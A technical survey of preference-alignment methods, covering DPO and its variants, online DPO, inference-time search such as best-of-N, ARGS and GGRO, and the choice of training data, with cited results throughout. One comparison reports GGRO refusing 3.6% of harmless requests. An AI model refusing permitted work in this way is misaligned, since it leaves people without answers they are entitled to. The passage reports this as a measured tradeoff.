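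Discarding so many pairs can hurt a model that has to learn more than one thing. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on preferences about safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised the share of safe answers from 71.8% to 80.8%. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86, because the model had learned from those pairs which safe answers were useful.

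A third approach changes the penalty behind the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proved that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the shared objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as the best response in it, the optimum of this version gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability. The paper's replacement for DPO, SquaredPO, in effect raises β for a response as it loses probability. In experiments, chosen responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO, and benchmark scores after one pass over the data were almost the same as DPO's.

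None of these has solved displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls it a critical issue and argues that a margin-based loss may be unsuitable for pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference.

### The three-response counterexample

Xu and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF can differ even with perfect optimization, because DPO doesn't constrain responses outside the preference dataset. If RLHF fits a reward model to the dataset as well as possible and then maximizes the shared objective exactly, the resulting policy also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset. But some policies that minimize the DPO loss could not be produced by RLHF in this way.

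By the derivation above, the optimal policy for a fitted reward has an implicit reward equal to the fitted one, up to a constant for each prompt. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as it can be. So even if the policy exploits errors in the reward model, it still minimizes the DPO loss.

For the second half, they use three possible responses and a dataset with one pair, in which y₁ is chosen over y₂.

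| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero when b is 0 and a is positive, however small, so the policy can put probability 0.9 on y₃ without raising the loss. RLHF can't reach this policy because its optimum scales each response's reference probability, which is zero for y₃.

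Real language models give every response a nonzero probability. But if the reference probability of y₃ were one in a million, the DPO loss would still allow the same policy. RLHF would still protect against y₃, but a large enough reward error could overcome that protection. At β = 0.1, a reward model that mistakenly scored y₃ 1.3 points above y₁ would make the two equally likely at the RLHF optimum.

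The theorem also covers every policy that minimizes the loss, including ones that training would never find. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each response, DPO would raise the score of y₁, lower that of y₂ and leave that of y₃ unchanged, and the probability of y₃ would fall. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of other responses, which can help or hurt. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, which is far below 0.9 but still an increase that no preference supported. The reward model made similar errors, but the KL penalty kept PPO from following them.

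Early stopping limits the drift because the policy starts at the reference model and moves away gradually. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and SquaredPO on pairs of Reddit post summaries. DPO's win rate against the original model was 51.8% after one pass over the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. However, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows, in a simplified model, that stopping early enough to protect pairs of similar responses can leave pairs of more distinct responses underfitted.

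Even one pass of DPO can be too much. Xu and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model that solved 15.2% of the test problems in CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. After one pass of DPO on stored correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none of them, and much of its output was meaningless code.

### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Researchers have proposed many variants of the DPO loss. In the table, h is the log-ratio defined above and m is a response's average log-probability per token.

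| Method | Loss for one example | Data | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]) | Pairs | Yes |
| IPO | (h(chosen) − h(rejected) − 1/(2β))² | Pairs | Yes |
| KTO (without weights and constants) | −σ(β · [h(y) − z]) if good, −σ(β · [z − h(y)]) if bad | Single labeled responses | Yes |
| SimPO | −log σ(β · [m(chosen) − m(rejected)] − γ) | Pairs | No |

IPO gives the gap a finite target. Most datasets have one label per pair, which makes every preference look certain, so DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap without limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO derives its loss from the probability of being preferred, without a Bradley-Terry reward. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and the loss penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. *Preference Learning Algorithms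 Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a perfect fit can still leave the ranking wrong. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 8 nats, the trained model still favors it by 3. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the gap, so it doesn't prevent displacement either. Both rows of the earlier worked example have a gap of 6 nats and so the same IPO loss.

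KTO trains on single responses labeled good or bad, for example by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it doesn't need pairs. Chen and colleagues note that it maximizes a utility function based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO compares each response's log-ratio with a reference point z, an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. The utility function flattens far from z, so an example that strongly contradicts the policy, perhaps because its label is wrong, has little influence. Developers can weight good and bad examples differently, which helps when one kind is scarce.

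SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory, and divides each log-probability by the response's length so that long responses aren't at a disadvantage. The constant γ sets a minimum lead for the chosen response. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, tuned DPO and SimPO over a wide range of settings on a Phi-3 model. At their best the two scored about the same, though SimPO's responses were 23% shorter. DPO's score fell more when the settings were good but not the best, so SimPO was the safer choice for a team that can't run a long search. SimPO's weakness is that its loss has no term to keep the policy near its starting point. Gupta and colleagues changed the shape of SimPO's reward to control displacement, and reported a relative gain of 7% to 10% over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

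### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but trains on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. A simple way to form a pair is to sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a verifier, and mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The trainer then updates the policy and samples new responses from it.

Iterative DPO runs the same loop in larger rounds, generating a whole dataset of new responses before each round of training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model and used the one a reward model scored highest as the chosen response. The next round started from the updated model. Xu and colleagues reset the reference model to the latest policy after every round, which lets the policy move further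 from the original model, like the moving reference in their PPO runs.

The rule for forming pairs can vary. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired the best response with a random one instead of the worst. If the model fails every attempt at a hard prompt, the chosen response has to come from elsewhere. In their programming experiments, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset in such cases.

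Fresh samples address the problem with y₃. Suppose the policy has drifted to a probability of 0.1 on y₁ and 0.9 on y₃. About a third of groups of four samples will contain both responses, and if the verifier scores y₁ higher, the next update lowers the probability of y₃. But the verifier has to be available throughout training, so DPO loses part of its original simplicity.

DPO also comes close to reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues studied a related loss that trains the differences in implicit reward between responses to match the differences in their scores from a reward model. With fresh samples and a squared error, this loss has the same gradient as RLOO, the leave-one-out policy-gradient method.

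## How does search align a model without changing its weights?

Because search doesn't change the weights, a developer can use it to align a model that only its owner can train, or switch to a new reward model without another training run. The simplest search method, best-of-N, scores finished responses. Other methods guide the model while it generates a response. They can find good responses with fewer samples, but they usually have to score unfinished text.

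### Best-of-N

Best-of-N samples N responses independently and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out the resulting distribution. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

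F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

In the earlier example, response B has F = 0.8 and F⁻ = 0.5, so its best-of-3 probability is 0.8³ − 0.5³ = 0.387. The formula depends only on the order of the scores. If C's reward rose from 2 to 200, the best-of-N probabilities would stay the same, but the optimal distribution would put nearly all its probability on C.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence from the original model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, and that the win rate against a single sample is at most N/(N + 1).

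| N | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | over 99.99% |

The limit on KL divergence from the original model grows with the logarithm of N, the number of responses sampled for each answer, so each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Moving 10 nats from the original model would take roughly 60,000 responses per answer.

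The win-rate limit comes from comparing the best of N candidates with one more sample. Each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the extra one wins 1/(N + 1) of the time. These wins are based on the verifier's scores, and people may disagree with them. With a flawed verifier, a larger N can make the answers worse.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers often treated it as exact. Their example is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-N can move at most 0.69 nats from this model, the distance to a model that always gives the better answer, but the formula keeps growing with N. In the example with A, B and C, best-of-3 is 0.36 nats from the original model, and the formula gives 0.43. The error is tiny when every individual response is improbable, as with long texts. If no response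 has a probability above one in a million, the formula overstates the distance at N = 16 by less than 0.0005 nats.

Coverage is a harder limit, because best-of-N can only select a good response if one is among its N samples. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, note that if good responses have a total probability p, at least one appears among N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1%, sixteen samples contain a good response only 15% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299 samples. In one of their tests, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests. Best-of-8 reduced this to 49% and best-of-32 to 44%, but best-of-64 reduced it no further. The average reward still rose between 32 and 64 samples, so errors in the reward model may also have contributed to this plateau.

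A variant called soft best-of-N chooses randomly among the N candidates, picking each with a probability proportional to exp(reward/β). With three candidates whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β amounts to sampling from the original model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies this variant as a way to make selection less sensitive to errors in the reward model.

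### Steering every token

Best-of-N discards whole responses, including any good passages in the losing ones. Token-level methods apply the reward at each step of writing instead. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced a widely used version. The model proposes its k most likely next tokens, the reward model scores the text so far with each of them attached, and the search adds the two sources of information. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the general rule as

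score(token) = log π_ref(token | prompt, text so far) + w · r(prompt, text so far + token)

The weight w sets the influence of the reward. Suppose one token has a log-probability of −0.5 and a reward of 0.2, and another has −1.5 and 1.2. With w = 1.5, their scores are −0.2 and 0.3, so the search takes the second token even though its probability under the model is lower. ARGS can either always take the highest-scoring token or sample tokens based on their scores.

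Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With 10 candidate tokens per step (k = 10) and a reward weight of w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.6% higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. GPT-4 rated ARGS's answer at least as good in 64.3% of comparisons. The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence, because the reward figure comes from the same reward model that guided ARGS. Considering 40 tokens per step instead of 10 made little difference. Raising w helped only up to a point, after which even the average reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favors tokens that raise the reward immediately but make the whole response worse.

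### The problem of scoring unfinished text

ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete responses to score incomplete ones, or prefixes. To reproduce the optimal distribution exactly, a prefix's score would have to be β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the model's own continuations. Suppose β is 1 and the model's continuation of a prefix has reward 2 in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%. The average of exp(reward) is 6.75, so the prefix's score should be 1.91. For real text nobody can compute this average exactly, and reward models aren't ordinarily trained to estimate it.

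Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can fit preferences between complete responses perfectly and still give partial responses arbitrary scores. In their extreme example, every partial response scores zero and the reward appears only with the last token. Token-level search would then have no guidance in choosing any token but the last.

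Real reward models do only slightly better than that. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut pairs of responses from HH-RLHF to the same length and checked whether reward models still gave the preferred response the higher score. The models did so for 57% of pairs cut to 5 tokens and 60% of pairs cut to 50, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because five tokens often contain little information about the rest of an answer.

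Rashid and colleagues address this by training the reward model on prefixes, giving each prefix the label of its complete response. With unlimited data, the model learns how likely one prefix is to lead to a winning response compared with another. Search with this reward model did better than ARGS in their experiments, although its policy still doesn't match any single RLHF policy.

The inherited labels are also noisy, because a good answer can start with an unpromising sentence. When Xie and colleagues used strong language models in place of human judges, the models' judgments of the prefixes matched the inherited labels less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Their method therefore drops pairs where a strong reward model's preference contradicts the inherited label, and gives more weight to pairs where that model is confident. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model,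 the new scorer raised the share of ARGS answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the original model's only from 56.3% to 57.0%. For search over longer chunks of text, the share rose from 68.0% to 74.3%.

Choosing better points at which to score a partial response can also make the verifier more accurate. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), known as CARDS, ends a segment where the language model is uncertain about what comes next, then uses an ordinary reward model to decide whether to keep it. On HH-RLHF, reward accuracy on these segments was closer to accuracy on full responses than it was with the other segmentation methods compared.

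### Beam search over chunks

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) guides a large language model with two small ones, one tuned on preferences and one untuned. It scores a text by subtracting the text's log-probability under the untuned model from its log-probability under the tuned one. This score is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β, and it suits unfinished text by construction.

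The search keeps W unfinished responses at a time:

1. For each of them, sample K continuations of L tokens from the large model.
2. Score the W × K extended texts with the two small models.
3. Keep the best W and repeat until they are complete.
4. Return the response with the highest score.

For example, with W = 2 and K = 2, each round produces four texts and discards two. If W = 1 and L is long enough to cover the whole response, the method becomes best-of-K.

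The log-probability difference is a sum over tokens, so every new token changes the score immediately. If the tuned model were exactly optimal for some reward, the difference for a prefix would equal the prefix's correct value divided by β, minus a constant shared by all prefixes. In practice, the tuned model is only approximately optimal, and its preferences may not suit the large model's answers.

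Even so, weak guides can help. Zhou and colleagues steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a tuned 7-billion-parameter model and its untuned version. The large model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models won only about 10% of comparisons. The method also raised GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's win rate from 16.0% to 20.1%. The guides take only text as input, so the method doesn't require a shared vocabulary or access to the large model's token probabilities.

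Choosing between chunks moves the output further from the original model per generated token than choosing between complete responses does. Suppose a response has five chunks and the search keeps the best of four candidates for each. It generates about as many tokens as best-of-4, but each chunk can add as much as 0.64 nats of KL divergence, so the total can reach 3.2 nats. Best-of-N would need 64 complete responses to reach that. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing chunk by chunk generally gives a similar tradeoff between reward and KL divergence with an N about ten times smaller. This helps only if the scores of unfinished text favor chunks that lead to better responses.

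### Spending more on the opening

The first sentence of a response often establishes a refusal or a friendly tone, and the rest follows from it, so *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) samples more candidates for the opening than for later parts. For a response in four blocks, its AdaSearch method might sample 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates instead of 3 for each, keeping the best candidate every time. Both schedules generate 12 blocks in total.

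The tests covered eight models and four datasets, on harmlessness, positive movie reviews and grade-school math. With the same budget as best-of-30, the front-loaded schedule scored higher than best-of-N in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of harmful questions, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 89% with AdaSearch and 75% with best-of-N. The front-loaded schedule did best, followed by equal sampling and then by sampling more at the end. Quamar and colleagues note that other tasks may need a different schedule, such as writing a story with a late plot twist or code that depends on its final return statement.

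AdaSearch commits to one block at a time, so a misleading early score can ruin the whole response. Tree search reduces this risk by keeping several branches alive and comparing them again later. The same paper's AdaBeam applies the front-loaded schedule to tree search, with many branches at the beginning and fewer toward the end.

### Sampling with a Markov chain

QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduced, avoids scoring unfinished text altogether. It starts with one complete response and revises it repeatedly:

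1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Keep the text before it and let the model write a new ending.
3. Score the complete new response, then accept it or keep the old one.

The probability of accepting the new response is

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · length_old / length_new)

When the two responses are equally long, QAlign always accepts a new one with a higher reward. With β = 0.5, it also has a 37% chance of accepting one whose reward is 0.5 lower, so the chain can leave a response that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The length ratio corrects for the random choice of position, and halves the chance of accepting a change from 100 to 200 tokens when the rewards are equal.

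This procedure is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose normalizing sum can't be computed. With enough steps, its samples follow the optimal distribution for the chosen β. The model's token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance formula, so QAlign needs the model only to continue a given text. For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote among the samples. For open-ended prompts, it returns the sample whose wording overlaps most with the others.

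More steps therefore bring QAlign closer to a fixed target, while a larger N keeps moving best-of-N toward higher rewards. Under an approximation derived by Faria and Smith, if the rewards of a model's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 behaves roughly like the optimal distribution at β = 0.62, and best-of-1,024 like the one at β = 0.32.

The guarantee applies only in the long run. Each revision depends on the one before, so a single chain can't run its steps in parallel, and successive responses share their openings. In a 500-token response, a random cut falls within the first ten tokens only 2% of the time, so QAlign rarely changes the opening, where AdaSearch uses most of its budget.

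### Following the reward model's gradient

All the methods so far take their candidates from the model's own samples. Gradient-guided methods also use the reward model's gradient to find which changes to the text would raise its score. They therefore need access to the reward model's weights, and they can't use a verifier such as a unit test, which has no gradient.

Since tokens are discrete, SEA, the method of Yuan and colleagues, works on the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible token at every position. It starts from a sampled response and repeats the update

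y ← y + η · ∇[log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β] + noise

where y now stands for the logits and η is the step size. After a fixed number of steps, SEA converts the logits back into text. In theory, this method, called Langevin dynamics, also converges to the optimal distribution, but SEA stops well before that. It changes all positions together, so it can repair a harmful opening even after the model has written the rest. On harmful requests, Yuan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 77.5% over the next best method.

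*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found that updating every position often produced incoherent text. Its method, GGRO, intervenes only when the language model is very uncertain about the next token. GGRO uses the reward gradient to choose one "nudging" token, inserts it, and lets the model continue normally until the next uncertain point. It tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. At the recommended threshold, nudging tokens made up about 10% of the response.

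Lin and Zhang compared the search methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one strong reward model. In the safety test, an attacker wrote a harmful opening for the model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions.

| Method | Successful attacks (lower is better) | Helpfulness score | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
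| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 34.9% | 8.39 | 51.2% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 7.34 | 49.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

GGRO's advantage is clearest on safety. Without the gradient, 38% of attacks succeeded against its segment-by-segment search, so the nudging tokens account for a substantial part of the gain. But GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, its lead over CARDS in the safety test shrank to about one point, within the variation between runs.

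Best-of-64 did better than ARGS, chunk-level beam search and CARDS on all three measures, which seems to contradict Quamar and colleagues' results. However, Lin and Zhang didn't give the methods equal computing budgets, and the two teams used different reward models. Still, the comparison shows that intervening earlier isn't always better than waiting for a complete response.

### Searching for a better prompt

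A developer can also leave the sampling alone and improve the prompt. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT examine about 14,000 preference pairs and rewrite each prompt to ask for whatever made the better response better. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite any user's prompt in this way. With GPT-4 as judge, a Vicuna 7B model given rewritten prompts beat its PPO-trained version by 13.8 percentage points (wins minus losses) and its DPO-trained version by 0.2 points. For the 13B model, the leads were 7.9 and 0.9 points. The results against DPO are practically ties, although the paper says its method outperforms both. Rewriting prompts for the DPO-trained models added another 11 to 13 points, so the two methods work well together. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that searches for a good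 instruction once per task. A language model reads records of successes and failures, proposes a revised instruction, and keeps it if the results improve. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. These tasks had measurable goals such as correct answers, so the result is weaker evidence about human preferences.

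## Which prompts and responses does each method need?

Suppose a developer has 30,000 prompts with labeled response pairs and a million unlabeled prompts from user logs. Offline DPO can train only on the 30,000 labeled prompts. RLHF and online DPO can fit a reward model to the labeled pairs and then train the policy on any prompt that the reward model can score reliably. Search has to handle every prompt a user types, though it may draw more samples for a hard one.

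Xu and colleagues note that another benefit of training on prompts without pairs is that the KL penalty also applies to responses outside the preference data, where DPO tends to drift. PPO could also train directly on the APPS programming problems, which come with test cases but no preferences. For DPO, Xu and colleagues first had to sample five programs per problem and use the tests to label them.

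Training prompts should resemble those the model will receive in use. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on real prompts from LMSYS, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and another on synthetic prompts. The same model wrote the responses in both datasets. On held-out LMSYS prompts, the copy trained on real prompts earned higher rewards and had a higher win rate. Scores on MT-Bench, a popular general test, fluctuated too much to show a difference.

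### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. Online DPO has the same problem when it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of K samples. For example, when the samples are programs and all K pass the tests, or all fail, the scores tie and there is no pair to train on.

When the policy solves a problem with probability p, all K attempts get the same result with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K.

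| Chance that one response is correct | Wasted groups, K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 68% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 91% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The figures are the same for easy prompts, so a 95% chance of success wastes as many groups as a 5% chance.

Difficulty filtering removes prompts that the model always solves or always fails. A trainer can let the model attempt every problem several times before training and keep only those with mixed results. With eight attempts per problem, however, the filter would discard two-thirds of the problems that the model solves 5% of the time, and the model may learn the most from these. The filter also goes out of date as the policy improves, because some discarded problems become useful while some of those kept become trivial.

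DAPO, a GRPO variant described earlier, filters during training instead, by discarding groups whose responses all get the same reward. The filtering therefore reflects the current policy, but the trainer still has to generate the responses it discards. At a 5% success rate and eight responses per group, it generates about 24 responses for each usable group.

A DPO trainer can also keep a hard prompt by taking the correct answer from elsewhere, as Xu and colleagues did on APPS. At all three model sizes, their DPO runs did no better than the supervised models they started from. On introductory problems, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 30.0% to 20.9% and the 13-billion one from 33.7% to 33.0%. PPO, which learned only from programs the policy wrote, lost 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters but gained 2.7 at 13 billion and 5.8 at 34 billion. Larger models find correct programs more often,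 which may explain why PPO helped them more, though the experiment didn't test this.

Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but small score differences cause another problem for online DPO. The DPO loss uses only the order of the two scores, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 3. When all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the policy trains on noise. The loss that Sun and colleagues studied avoids this by fitting the size of the difference.

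### When the data don't match the model

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested how much worse DPO performs when its pairs differ from the model's own writing. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The chosen response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, an unrelated public set of instructions and answers. The table gives helpfulness scores relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

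| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe SafeRLHF responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe SafeRLHF responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

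Fine-tuning on matching data before DPO raised the safety rate by 16 points. In the repeated rounds, the fine-tuned model generated new responses, a learned reward model labeled them, and the latest policy became the next reference model. Safety reached 99.9% in the third round. This result can't be attributed to the new responses alone, because these runs also used extra labels and changed the reference model between rounds.

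After four rounds, DPO was as safe as PPO, but its helpfulness had not recovered and was still 4.7 points below that of PPO started from the mismatched Alpaca model. PPO was less exposed to the mismatch because only its reward model learned from the dataset's responses, while its policy trained on responses it generated itself.

### When another model's responses help

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a model's own responses are often better training data than another model's. *CroCo* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with DPO on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, while training on EuroLLM's own responses improved results in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, although the smaller Aya model may also have written worse answers.

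Pairs from a much stronger model can work better than a model's own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only had supervised fine-tuning did much better when trained on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than on its own pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had already gone through more extensive instruction tuning, did better on their own pairs.

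Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found a similar split among three models. They compared each model's own pairs with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, and used one preference model to label both sets. The results are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before training | After UltraFeedback pairs | After its own pairs |
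|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Zephyr 7B after one round on UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |

Zephyr had to be trained first on other models' responses, then on its own. With two rounds on its own responses, it reached only 19.2%. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely writes a high-reward response, so comparing its samples gives little information about what a good answer looks like. Varied responses from other models provide that information, and the improved model can then refine its own responses.

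In one experiment, researchers trained Zephyr on either UltraFeedback pairs or pairs written by Llama-3, which were higher in quality but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points and the UltraFeedback pairs added 12.7. In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points and the UltraFeedback pairs added 3.0. Variety therefore seemed to matter more in the first round, and quality in the second.

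The paper also gives a simple way to choose a source of responses before training. A preference model compares the policy's responses with those in the existing dataset, and the trainer uses whichever set wins more often. Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. This rule picked the better source for eight of the nine starting points in the main experiment. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where its new responses won 58% of comparisons but UltraFeedback pairs still produced the larger gain.

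The best source of responses may also depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same prompts and changed only where the responses came from. Using the model's own responses led to win rates that were 5.7 points higher on math and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts in total, so these category results are uncertain, especially the smaller ones.

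With the same number of pairs, an equal mixture of the model's own responses and other models' responses did best overall. It reached 29.4%, compared with 27.9% for other models' responses alone and 27.3% for the model's own. On a weaker starting model, the mixture reached 20.6%, compared with 14.2% and 15.2%. Even a little mixing can help. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* replaced 10% of a high-quality dataset with pairs that included the model's own responses, and the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% brought no further gain. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change added only about two points.

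### Better chosen responses or a wider gap?

A DPO pair can be useful because its chosen response is good or because its rejected response is much worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separated the two effects by using a reward model to sort responses by quality. When the chosen responses improved but the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen responses stayed the same and worse rejected ones widened the gap, it rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

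The paper's theory helps to explain this. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and the dataset draws from them independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l equals π_ref, the two cancel, and the best policy reproduces the chosen responses.

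If people or a stronger model write the chosen responses in advance, generating fresh rejected responses with the current policy adds little. For small β, the DPO gradient is then close to the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. In the experiment, this version of DPO reached 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%.

The chosen responses don't have to be excellent, however. Pairs with a chosen response from the second-worst of five quality levels and a rejected response from the worst still raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. With the best responses as chosen, it reached 36.5%.

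### Two responses per prompt or more

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the number of responses by treating a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge of quality. They used it both to label responses to 120,000 LMSYS prompts and to measure success, which avoids the usual doubt about whether a benchmark measures what the training data reward. RPO in the table is their loss, which fits the sizes of the score differences.

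| Training | Responses per prompt | Scores during online training | Win rate, 8B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2 | none | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline RPO | 2 | none | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Offline RPO | 4 | none | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO | 4 | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RPO | 4 | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The win rates are against the starting model, on held-out LMSYS prompts. Going from two responses per prompt to four made no clear difference offline. The study didn't test this online or with larger groups. It used numerical scores, but with a pass-or-fail verifier, larger groups waste fewer prompts.

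Sampling more responses can also help a method that trains on only two of them, because it improves the chosen one. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of two samples is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03 and the best of sixteen 1.77. In the NVIDIA data, the chosen response in each pair was already the best of several, which may be why adding more responses to the loss helped little.

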